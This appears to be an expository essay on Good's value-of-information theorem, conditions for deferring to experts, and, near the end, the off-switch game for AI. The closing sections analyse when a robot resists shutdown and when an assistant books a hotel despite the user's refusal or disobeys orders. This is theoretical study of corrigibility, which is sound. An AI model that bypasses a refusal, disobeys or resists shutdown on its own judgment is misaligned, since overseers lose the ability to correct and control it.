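- **Equivalence.** For a rational agent, learning the answer to Q and then choosing from M leads to the same outcome as choosing from M(Q).

By Questions, looking answers some question Q. By Conditionality, choosing from M(Q) is at least as good as choosing from M. By Equivalence, looking first amounts to choosing from M(Q), so looking first is at least as good as choosing from M without looking.

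The clock is a counterexample to Questions, because its possible contents overlap and so can't all be complete answers to one question. A glance makes the bettor's choice depend on the world, but in the worst possible pattern, which she would never choose from a list of policies.

Allais's preferences are a counterexample to Equivalence. In the lottery described earlier, options A and B both pay £1m on tickets 1 to 89. The policy "A on tickets 1 to 89, B on the rest" therefore pays exactly what B pays, and the reverse policy pays what A pays. These policies add no new payoffs, so someone who prefers A to B chooses A with or without them on the menu. But if she learns whether the ticket is above 89 before she chooses, she may take B, which she now rejects.

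### The clock bets under each policy

For the bets at 60 cents, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Bet when the hand is at 52 | Value in cents | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose without looking | Neither | 0 | Nothing |
| Look, then conditionalize on E | ODD | −60 | An ordinary glance, as Ahmed and Salow describe it |
| Look, then conditionalize on R(E) | EVEN | 40 | Certainty about the exact position |
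| Fix the best dependence in advance | EVEN | 40 | A device that detects whether D is odd or even |

The last two policies pay the same, but a bettor who uses the device doesn't have to know anything about the hand. She can be 50 percent confident that D is odd and still be certain she will gain 40 cents.

The device also protects her if she glances at the clock afterwards. The losing bet will then look worth buying, but she still knows that the device will place the winning bet, which is worth 40 cents, so she won't want to override it. If she had only resolved not to bet, a glance would make her want to break the resolution.

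The limitation is that she may have no such device. Conditionality then only allows her to choose an option outright, and she is still better off not looking.

### Das's case against changing the rule

Conditionality therefore doesn't show that free evidence is always worth gathering. Das argues that changing the update rule doesn't show this either, at least not without creating another problem. He proves that, under any update rule, gathering evidence can hurt when it is certain to raise the agent's credence in some claim. A replacement for conditionalization must therefore avoid this kind of bias, and Das thinks it can do so only by making the agent ignore evidence.

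In the red wall example with false evidence, the viewer gets the same evidence in both worlds, so any rule gives her the same credences in both. She avoids bias only if her credence in red stays at 0.99. Conditionalizing on R(E) keeps it there, because R(E) includes both worlds. But her evidence entails that the wall is red, and Das thinks evidence conclusively supports whatever it entails. He adds that if an agent may not become more confident about the world while some sceptical possibility remains open, it is hard to see how she could ever be justifiably confident of anything.

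The sandalwood wall, where evidence is always true, is a harder case for the rule. In RO, the wall is red but made of ordinary wood, and the viewer's evidence is that the wall is red. She receives exactly this evidence only in RO, so under the new rule she becomes certain that the wall is not sandalwood, even though it smells of sandalwood and she has learned only its colour.

Das argues that her evidence supports RS, the claim that the wall is both red and sandalwood. He relies on the symmetry principle that if learning Q would increase the support for P, then learning P would increase the support for Q. For example, learning that a card is the five of spades would conclusively support the claim that it is black, so learning that it is black gives some support to the claim that it is the five of spades. Likewise, learning RS would conclusively support the claim that the wall is red, so learning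 that it is red should support RS. By similar reasoning, she gets support for RS in all three worlds, and any rule that avoids bias must ignore some of this support.

The best answer to this is an example that Gallow takes from Salow. A woman wants to believe that she is popular, and her credence that she is starts at 1/3. She asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. Suppose the woman learns that this cup is empty but doesn't learn that she has learned it. If she conditionalizes, her credence that she is popular rises to 1/2 whichever cup the friend lifts. If they keep playing, it rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

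Gallow calls this self-delusion, and treats it as non-negotiable that no rational agent can plan to become more confident of something whatever the outcome. Salow concludes that agents can always tell what their evidence is, while Gallow concludes that agents who can't tell should not conditionalize. Yet Das's principle of symmetry permits every step. Learning that the ball is under cup 2 would make the woman certain that cup 1 is empty, so by symmetry, learning that cup 1 is empty should support the claim that the ball is under cup 2. This is a strong reason to doubt the principle when an agent knows in advance that everything she might learn would support the same claim.

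Giving up symmetry also allows a milder rule for the sandalwood wall than conditionalizing on R(E). Under this rule, the viewer is certain of RS in RS. In RO, she is certain that the wall is red, but keeps her credence in RS at 0.99 and puts 0.01 on RO. In WS, where the wall is white sandalwood, she is certain that it is sandalwood, with credence 0.99 in RS and 0.01 in WS. She is then certain of everything she has learned in each world, and she never has to conclude that one of her senses has failed.

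This rule makes looking safe in every decision. A fair coin toss could divide RS into two halves, one grouped with RO and the other with WS. The two groups form a partition, and her credences in RO and WS are those she would get by conditionalizing on her group. By Good's theorem, choosing by group is at least as good as choosing without looking. In RS she does at least as well as she would by group, because she picks the best option for that world. With the bet on RS and the sure payment of 0.9925, looking is now worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9925, or about 0.9999.

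The rule resembles Dorst's proposal to divide RS, but it avoids Das's objection that nothing in RO would let the viewer rule out half of the RS-worlds, because she doesn't rule any of them out and only declines to become more confident of RS. When evidence can be false, no such rule is available, and one has to deny that an agent should always be certain of what her evidence entails. That seems reasonable if she knows that her evidence might be false, and a credence of 0.99 is hardly sceptical. But it leaves open how she could have become so confident in the first place. Das doubts that anyone has reasons, prior to all experience, to dismiss the possibility that the senses mislead.

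## When to let an expert's opinions decide

An agent who looks before choosing leaves the decision to her later self. She doesn't yet know what her later self will think, so she is much like a patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment. Good's theorem shows that the later self deserves this trust if the observation is partitional. In the unmarked clock example, the later self doesn't deserve it, even though she has more evidence.

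Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues ask in *Deference Done Better* (2021) what an agent must think of an expert before she should let it decide for her. For them, an expert can be a well-informed person, her later self, the opinions that her present evidence supports, or the objective chances.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

For each world w, let P_w be the expert's probability function in w. The agent knows her own credences, Cr, but may be unsure of the expert's, because these can differ from world to world. If the expert is the agent's later self and she conditionalizes, P_w is Cr conditional on E(w). Other experts may form their opinions in other ways.

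Suppose there are two worlds, a and b, and the expert's credence in a is 0.7 in world a and 0.4 in world b. In world a, the expert gives b a credence of 0.3, so it is only 0.7 confident that the expert's credence in a is 0.7. This expert is modest, meaning that it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones.

Being modest is different from being unsure about the subject. After the tip, the bettor's later self is still unsure whether Red Rum will win, but she isn't modest. When someone looks at the crimson wall, her later self is modest because she can't tell what her evidence is. A person may also be modest just because she suspects a colleague knows more. Objective chances may be modest too. On some theories, the present chances depend on the whole history of the world, including its future, and there is some chance of a future that would have made them different.

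### Copying the expert

The standard principle of deference, Reflection, requires the agent's credences, conditional on the expert having certain credences, to match the expert's. When the expert is the agent's later self, this is Skyrms's condition M, which was enough to extend Good's theorem to uncertain evidence.

An agent who thinks the expert may be modest can't satisfy Reflection. In the example, the expert's credence in a is 0.7 only in world a. If the agent supposes that the expert's credence in a is 0.7, she must be certain of a on that supposition, but Reflection requires her credence in a to be 0.7. The same conflict arises for any modest expert. If the agent supposes that the expert has a particular set of opinions, she must then be certain that the expert has them. A modest expert with those opinions is not certain that it has them, so the agent can't share all of its opinions.

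Ned Hall, David Lewis, Adam Elga and others have defended a weaker principle, New Reflection. Given that the expert has certain credences, the agent adopts the credences the expert would have after learning that fact. In the example, the expert in world a would then become certain of a, as the agent does.

New Reflection allows deference to modest experts, but also to some terrible ones. The table shows two experts and an agent who gives each world a credence of 0.5.

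| | In world a | In world b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's credence in a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Anti-expert's credence in a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Modest expert's credence in a | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The anti-expert gives the wrong world a credence of 0.8 whichever world is actual. The agent still satisfies New Reflection, because an anti-expert who learned which opinions were the expert's would become certain of the right world. But if she bets a dollar on one of the worlds at even odds and lets the anti-expert choose which, she is certain to lose the dollar, because it always picks the wrong world. By her own credences, either bet has an expected value of 0.

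### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to give it power of attorney, so that its probabilities and the agent's own utilities determine her choices. The value of deferring, V(defer), has the same formula as V(look), except that the expert's probabilities pick the option in each world. Under their condition, called Value, an agent values an expert if, for every decision, V(defer) is at least as high as the expected utility of any option she could choose herself.

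The agent in the table values the modest expert. At even odds, this expert picks the winning bet in both worlds. The agent wouldn't pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a is actual. The expert would buy it in world a and refuse it in world b, so deferring has an expected gain of 7.5 cents. At 15 cents, both would buy the ticket in either world, and at 95 cents, neither would. Deferring can't hurt the agent in any decision, because in each world the expert is more confident of the truth than she is.

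Some philosophers suggest that an agent who defers should have the credence she expects the expert to have. This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for Value. The agent is right to defer to the modest expert, even though she expects the expert's credence in a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is higher than her own. She expects the anti-expert's credence to be exactly 0.5, the same as her own, but she would be wrong to defer to the anti-expert.

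If the agent is certain that the expert isn't modest, Value is equivalent to Reflection. Otherwise, Value is weaker than Reflection but stronger than New Reflection. If New Reflection fails, there is a bet that is called off unless the expert has some particular opinions. The agent wants to refuse this bet, but the expert with those opinions would accept it.

### Agreeing above a threshold

Value covers every possible decision, so it is hard to check directly. Dorst had earlier looked for an equivalent condition on credences, starting from a diagnosis of why Reflection fails. In his example, one of a panel's two members is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and her colleague is 0.5 confident that she is. If the expert is 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert, the expert must be the colleague. Someone who learns that the expert has this credence should lower her own credence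 that Imani is the expert to 0, but Reflection requires it to be 0.5.

Here 0.5 was the lowest credence the expert could have had. If expert opinion tends to correlate with the truth, learning that the expert's credence is 0.5 is therefore evidence against Imani. Learning that the credence is at least some number only rules out lower ones, so it can't be evidence against her. This suggests a principle that Dorst calls Simple Trust: given that the expert's credence in H is at least t, the agent's credence in H is at least t. The principle also covers "at most t", since it can be applied to the negation of H.

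Simple Trust ties the agent's opinions to the expert's without requiring them to match exactly. If the agent is 0.9 confident that a doctor is at least 0.9 confident of a diagnosis, she must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 confident of it herself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contains a similar result about an idealized reasoner that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences over time. The reasoner's present probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above some number, is at least roughly that number.

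Dorst then extended the principle to conditional credences. The extended principle, Trust, requires the agent's credence in H to be at least t, given both G and that the expert's credence in H given G is at least t. He proved that Value implies Trust, and that the converse holds for experts who all start from the same prior and conditionalize it on their evidence. He conjectured that the converse holds in general.

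The conjecture is false. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, who co-wrote *Deference Done Better* with others, found a counterexample with the help of a computer. An option pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three worlds is actual, and the alternative pays nothing.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | Expected value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the option | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Agent's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
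| Expert's credences in w1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences in w2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences in w3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent trusts this expert about every proposition. For example, the expert's credence in w1 is at least 0.3 only in w1 and w3. The agent's credence in w1, given that the actual world is one of these two, is 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. But the expert would take the option in every world, and the agent expects this to lose 0.26. She expects to do better by declining it herself, so she doesn't value the expert.

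### Trusting every estimate

Trust fails to guarantee Value because it covers only propositions, while an option can have a different payoff in every world. Dorst and colleagues therefore extend it to quantities, which are numbers that depend on the world, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. A person's estimate of a quantity is its expected value, calculated with her credences. Their principle, Total Trust, requires that for any quantity, conditional on the expert's estimate being at least t, the agent's estimate is also at least t.

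A credence in a proposition is an estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Total Trust therefore includes Simple Trust, and it also implies Trust. Total Trust fails in the three-world example. The expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 0.3 in every world, so supposing that it is at least 0.3 tells the agent nothing new, and her own estimate stays at −0.26.

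Total Trust and Value are equivalent. To see that Value implies Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity X and number t. The agent can choose between X and a fixed payment just below t. If the payment is close enough to t, the expert picks X exactly when its estimate of X is at least t. The agent expects X to pay less than the fixed payment in those cases, and in all other cases she gets the payment anyway. She would therefore rather take the payment than let the expert choose, so Value fails. Das used the same kind of choice to show that biased inquiries can hurt.

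The argument in the other direction is easy when there are only two options, A and B. Let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The expert picks A when its estimate of X is at least 0. By Total Trust, the agent also expects A to do at least as well as B in those cases, so letting the expert decide is at least as good as always choosing B. By the same argument with A and B swapped, letting the expert decide is also at least as good as always choosing A.

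When there are more options, the proof compares each one with the policy of letting the expert decide. Suppose the agent satisfies Total Trust but expects some option to do better than this policy.

1. By Total Trust, there must be a world she considers possible in which the expert also expects that option to do better than the policy. The expert in that world expects the option it would pick itself to beat the policy by at least as much. (Only a modest expert can think this, since an immodest one is certain that the policy leads to its own pick.)
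2. Among the worlds she considers possible, find the one where the expert expects its own pick to beat the policy by the most. Call that pick A and the margin g.
3. Now take all the worlds where the expert expects A to beat the policy by at least g. The expert must pick A in each of them, because if it preferred another option, it would expect that option to beat the policy by more than g.
4. In those worlds, the policy leads to A, so the two have the same payoff. Given that the expert's estimate of the difference is at least g, the agent's estimate is therefore 0. Since g is positive, this contradicts Total Trust.

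This outline assumes that the expert always has a single best option. Ties make the full proof much longer.

### The clock again

Suppose the expert is the bettor's later self, after she has glanced at the unmarked clock. Her later credence that the number is odd will be 2/3 if the number is even and 1/3 if it is odd. So if that later credence is at least 2/3, the number must be even. Total Trust requires her present credence that the number is odd, conditional on her later credence being at least 2/3, to be at least 2/3, but it is 0.

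New Reflection is satisfied even though her later self is an anti-expert about whether the hand's position is odd or even. Her later self would become certain of the hand's position if it learned which opinions it had, and she becomes certain of the same position when she supposes that it has those opinions.

On other questions, she can defer to her later self. Her later credence that the hand is at 52 is at least 1/3 only if the hand is at 51, 52 or 53. Given that it is at one of these, her present credence in 52 is also 1/3. So she can safely let her later self decide whether to buy a ticket that pays if the hand is at 52.

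The table applies the principles to several of the observations and experts described so far.

| Expert | Reflection | New Reflection | Trust | Total Trust, and so Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor after the tip on Red Rum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viewer of the red wall, evidence always true | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Viewer of the red wall, evidence can be false | No | No | No | No |
| Viewer of the sandalwood wall, three worlds | No | Yes | No | No |
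| Bettor after a glance at the clock | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-expert | No | Yes | No | No |
| Modest expert (0.9 and 0.8 on the true world) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert in the three-world counterexample | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these verdicts follow from the conditions on evidence discussed earlier. Dorst shows that Trust requires positive introspection, which fails in the clock case. Trust also requires the evidence to make certain that whatever it makes certain is true. The sandalwood wall meets both conditions but isn't nested.

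### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

A natural reason for an agent to let an expert decide is that she expects the expert's opinions to be more accurate than her own. She can treat the choice of what to believe as a decision whose payoff is accuracy. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the expert would choose its own opinions, so an agent who values the expert expects those opinions to be at least as accurate as hers.

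The converse depends on what one measures. Levinstein had already shown that Simple Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself about every proposition, on any standard measure. The three-world example shows that this is too weak for Value. But Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust about a quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as one's own, on every strictly proper measure for estimates. One such measure penalizes an estimate mainly for being on the wrong side of zero. On this measure, the agent in the three-world example expects the expert's estimate of the payoff to be less accurate than her own, with an inaccuracy of 1.107 compared with 1.082.

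An agent can expect an expert to be more accurate by one measure and still violate Simple Trust. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in three worlds, w1, w2 and w3. In w1 and w2, the expert has credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and in w3 it has the same credences as the agent. The agent expects the expert to have a lower squared error about every proposition. But given that the expert's credence in w1 is at least 0.9, the agent's credence in w1 is only 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so Simple Trust fails. Someone who thinks squared error is the only correct measure of accuracy must therefore accept that expecting an expert to be more accurate isn't always enough reason to let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues prefer to allow many measures.

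Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof that makes the connection with decisions more direct. It uses a measure from Jason Konek that scores opinions by the gambles they lead someone to accept or refuse. The mistakes are accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that would have won. Inaccuracy is the total size of these mistakes over all possible gambles, with some gambles weighted more than others. When the agent compares her inaccuracy with the expert's, the gambles on which they agree cancel out. If Total Trust holds, she expects to gain from the gambles that only the expert would accept and to lose from those that only she would accept. If Total Trust fails, some weighting makes her expect the expert to be less accurate than she is.

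### Which experts qualify

The tests so far for whether an agent values an expert require checking all decisions or all quantities. Dorst and colleagues also find a test that uses only the credences. A candidate is a set of opinions that the agent thinks the expert might have. Its informed opinions are the ones it would have if it learned that it was the expert. A candidate is modestly informed if its actual opinions are a weighted average of its own informed opinions and the actual opinions of the other candidates it considers possible, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

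They prove (Theorem 4.1) that an agent values an expert if and only if every candidate is modestly informed and the agent's own opinions are a weighted average of the candidates'. For experts who conditionalize a shared prior on their evidence, this result addresses the same question as Geanakoplos's theorem about nested observations.

With two worlds, one can check this from the credences in a. In world a, the modest expert's credence is 0.9, which lies between its informed credence of 1 and the other candidate's credence of 0.2, so this candidate is modestly informed. The anti-expert's credence in world a is 0.2, which doesn't lie between 1 and 0.8. To value the modest expert, the agent must also have a credence between 0.2 and 0.9. If her credence in a were 0.95, she would want to buy a ticket on a for 92 cents, but this expert would never buy it.

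The three-world counterexample fails only this last requirement. Every candidate is modestly informed, but the agent's opinions aren't an average of theirs. All the candidates expect the option to gain, so any average of them would too. Someone whose credences were the simple average of the three candidates' (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) would value the same expert.

In another example, the problem is the candidates themselves. The table gives two versions of an expert that differ only in the expert's opinions in w2.

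| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in w1 | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Expert's credences in w2, version 1 | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| Expert's credences in w2, version 2 | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| Expert's credences in w3 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

An agent with equal credences in the three worlds values version 1. The candidate in w2 is a weighted average of certainty in w2 (weight 1/3), the candidate in w1 (7/12) and the candidate in w3 (1/12). In version 2, the weight on the candidate in w3 would have to be −1/6, so nobody can value that expert. For example, if a quantity equals 5 in w1, −1 in w2 and −10 in w3, the version 2 expert's estimate of it is positive only in w2, where the quantity is negative.

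Dorst et al. illustrate the condition with colleagues who reason about the same evidence, form different hunches, and then discover that they disagree. The informed opinions correspond to the hunch of whoever reasoned well. The condition allows that person to keep her hunch, adopt the others' considered opinions, or settle anywhere in between, whereas Reflection would allow only the first two.

### Sure losses with fixed options

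Philosophers often test a rule for changing one's mind by asking whether someone could exploit it for a guaranteed profit. A bookmaker offers the agent one set of bets before the change and another afterwards. She can refuse either set, but if the rule is exploitable and she does what seems best each time, she loses money in every world.

For example, suppose that before the viewer of the sandalwood wall has looked or smelled, someone offers her 99.2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the wall is both red and sandalwood. The ticket is worth 99 cents to her, so she sells it. After looking and smelling, she is at least 99.5 percent confident that it will pay, so she buys it back for 99.25 cents. She has lost 0.05 cents whatever the wall is like.

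Dorst and colleagues show that a scheme like this exists whenever an agent doesn't value the opinions she is about to adopt. Given her present credences, she prefers some option to whatever she would choose using her later opinions. Before she adopts them, she agrees to pay a small fee to swap the payoff of her later choice for the payoff of that option. Once she has adopted them, she agrees to reverse the swap, and she has lost the fee. If she does value her later opinions, no such scheme is possible, because she can refuse both times and so neither decision has a negative expected value by her present credences.

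This result seems to conflict with work by Williamson and Das, who show that an agent can expect to lose money even after some changes that satisfy Value. In their schemes, the agent pays the highest price she is willing to pay for each bet, and this price can vary between worlds. In the red wall case where evidence is always true, suppose the viewer buys a ticket that pays a dollar if the wall is red. If the wall is red, she pays a dollar and breaks even, and if it is white, she pays 99 cents and loses it. Her expected loss is about one cent, although looking at this wall can't hurt her in any decision with fixed options.

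Dorst and colleagues reply that a ticket for a dollar and a ticket for 99 cents are different options. They are inclined to think that losses of this kind don't show irrationality, but they say the question needs more discussion. The scheme for the wall also works only if the viewer ignores the price, because she could infer from a price of 99 cents that the wall is white.

### Deference on one question

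Few experts deserve deference about everything. People defer to weather forecasters about the weather, for example, but not about cooking. For an agent to defer to an expert on one question, Value or Total Trust needs to hold only for decisions or quantities that depend on the answer.

*Local Trust*, an explanatory post based on the 2021 paper, gives an example with a forecaster who announces one of four probabilities of rain.

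| Forecast | How likely the listener thinks this forecast is | Her credence in rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing the forecast, the listener's credence in rain is 0.4. Given that the forecast is at least 75 percent, her credence is (1/15 + 7/30)/(2/5), which is 0.75. The other thresholds also meet the condition, so she totally trusts the forecaster about rain. But if she hears that the forecast is exactly 75 percent, her credence becomes 0.7. She thinks this forecast is slightly overconfident, so she doesn't copy it.

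Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. The listener can decide now whether to buy it, defer by letting the forecaster's probability determine whether she buys it, or ask for the forecast and then choose for herself. The table shows her expected gain in cents.

| Price of the ticket | Choosing at once | Deferring | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 10 | 10 |
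| 72 cents | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

At 72 cents, the forecaster would buy the ticket after a forecast of 75 percent, but the listener would buy it only after a forecast of 100 percent. Asking therefore does better than deferring, and both do better than choosing at once. Total Trust guarantees only that deferring does at least as well as choosing at once.

The gap between asking and deferring can be much larger. The comments on *Local Trust* include an example of a forecaster who says 60 percent whenever it is going to rain and 40 percent whenever it isn't. A listener who knows this and starts at 50 percent can tell from the forecast whether it will rain. At a price of 50 cents, deferring and asking are both worth 25 cents. At 90 cents, deferring is worth nothing because the forecaster never buys, while asking is worth 5 cents.

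The listener satisfies Total Trust about rain without satisfying Reflection, even if neither forecaster is modest, meaning that each is certain of her own credences. This couldn't happen if she deferred about everything, because Total Trust and Reflection are then equivalent for experts who aren't modest. The difference comes from bets that depend on the forecast as well as the weather. Suppose the 72-cent ticket is valid only if the forecast is 75 percent, and the buyer otherwise gets her money back. The forecaster would buy it after giving that forecast, but the listener expects this to lose money. She should therefore let the forecaster decide about ordinary bets on rain but not about this one.

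Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone who values an expert on a question also totally trusts it on that question. They conjecture the converse. With only two options, the short argument for Value still works, apart from ties, because the difference between the options' payoffs depends only on the answer to the question.

### When the expert wants something else

Value assumes that the expert uses the agent's utilities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption to study when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. They think real experts rarely satisfy even Total Trust, and letting an expert with different utilities make every decision requires more than Total Trust. If the expert is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, it also requires that an agent who learned them would agree with the expert's preferences.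 They also think delegation is easier to justify for a limited range of decisions, or when the agent only needs to do better on average over the decisions she is likely to face.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it has an expected value of 2. Bob will learn one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's utilities, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he leaves it closed unless he has ruled out −5. Letting him decide is then worth about 1.92 to Alice, which is less than the 2 she expects from opening the box herself, so she should choose for herself.

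## The off-switch argument for deferring to a human

Alice shouldn't let Bob decide for her, because he wants different things. A machine that aimed only at what its user wants wouldn't have conflicting goals, but it would still have to find out what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell) argues that such a machine has a reason to let its user switch it off, because her decision gives it information about her preferences.

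The game responds to an older worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Nate Soares and others had tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

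### The game and its theorem

A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. She knows U but can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's payoff is the human's utility, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, which pays U.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. If she permits the action, the payoff is U, and if she switches the robot off, the payoff is 0.

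Let G be the robot's expected gain from the action, the sum of each positive value of U multiplied by its probability. Let L be the expected loss, calculated the same way from the negative values and written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. If the human permits exactly the actions that aren't bad for her, she allows every gain and blocks every loss, so deferring is worth G.

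Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Neither number can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, both numbers are positive and deferring is strictly best, which is the game's main theorem. This holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good, although L is then small, so deferring gains little over acting.

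Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The robot learns from the human's answer whether U is negative, and the two possible answers form a partition. A robot that heard the answer and then chose for itself would act after a yes and switch itself off after a no. Deferring has the same result, so by Good's theorem it can't lower the robot's expected utility.

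The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the off switch were instead triggered at random, say by lightning, waiting would give the robot some chance of acting and some chance of shutting down, which is never better than choosing the better of the two. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it is sure that U is positive, it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something if the human might stop it by mistake.

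These theorems are about idealised agents and don't establish how any existing system responds to a shutdown command. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that one can describe AI agents as following rules such as maximising expected utility, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

### Booking the hotel

Russell illustrates the game in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the assistant that might book Alice an expensive hotel. Suppose the assistant thinks that the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The utility then has a 60 percent chance of being positive, with an average of 30, and a 40 percent chance of being negative, with an average of −20. So G is 18, L is 8, and booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant proposes the booking and Alice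 decides, the expected utility is 18.

Neth adds a case where the assistant is more confident that Alice would like the hotel. The utility of booking is now anywhere between −10 and 90, with a 90 percent chance that she would like it, and booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

### Asking is not deferring

So far, Alice's answer has always matched her preferences. Neth lists several ways this could fail. The assistant might mishear her, she might lie or deceive herself, or she might have a strategic reason to give a misleading answer. Suppose that, whether or not she would like the hotel, there is a probability e that her answer is the wrong one. Deferring then loses a share e of the gains, because she sometimes refuses a hotel she would like, and incurs a share e of the losses. It is worth:

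(1 − e) × 40.5 − e × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41e

This is less than 40 once e exceeds about 1.2 percent, and the assistant then does better by booking without deferring.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. Alice's answer is a noisy signal, like the tipster's forecast, so it is still partitional. But the theorem is about an assistant that asks and remains free to choose, and an assistant that defers can't book if Alice refuses.

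| Rate of misleading answers | Booking at once | Deferring | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 36.4 | 40 |

At 2 percent, Alice refuses in 116 of every 1,000 cases. In 18 of those 116, she would have liked the hotel, on average by a lot. Booking after a refusal still has an expected utility of about 2.8, so the assistant books whatever she says. Asking is therefore worth exactly as much as booking at once. The assistant has no reason to avoid asking Alice, but her refusal doesn't stop it from booking.

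In general, when the action looks worthwhile in advance, deferring beats acting only if e is less than L/(G + L). In Russell's original example, this limit is 8/26, so the assistant should defer even if almost 31 percent of Alice's answers are misleading. As the assistant grows more confident that the action is good, L shrinks and the limit approaches zero. So for any e above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant does better by acting than by deferring.

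### Humans who make mistakes

The same formula applies if the assistant hears Alice perfectly but she sometimes chooses badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the robot have any beliefs about U and the human make mistakes at different rates for good and bad actions. It models a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who, with some probability, has the opposite preferences. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

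If Alice wrongly refuses a good action with probability f and wrongly permits a bad one with probability g, deferring is worth (1 − f)G − gL. In the confident hotel case, only the chance of a wrong refusal gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. If she never refuses a hotel she would like, deferring is at least as good as booking at once, however often she approves one she would dislike, because the assistant would have booked that one anyway.

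The value of deferring also depends on which decisions the human gets wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a "noisily rational" human, who permits an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is zero she is never wrong, and as it grows her choices become random. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If Alice is like this and β is 2, she gives the wrong answer almost 3 percent of the time, but deferring to her is still worth about 40.4. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate but was equally likely to make them at every level of utility, booking at once would be the better choice.

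For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², *The Off-Switch Game* gives the advantage of deferring over the next best option:

σ² × (the average slope of the human's probability of permitting the action, as U increases) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrides the robot's own best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her decision depends more strongly on what is good for her. A car driving a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and its passenger has poor judgement, so it has good reason not to offer the toddler an off switch.

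A designer who makes the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, to get more deference, also makes it worse at choosing what to propose. In simulations with normally distributed preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian calculation. Extra uncertainty reduces this value, more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

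Orders raise the same issue as permissions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who repeatedly tells a robot which of several actions to take. The robot tries to infer her preferences from her orders, and can disobey. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human always orders the best action. If she doesn't, a robot with a correct model of her does better on average than one that always obeys, because it hears the order before choosing and can still obey. As it learns her preferences, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because bad orders reveal less about her preferences.

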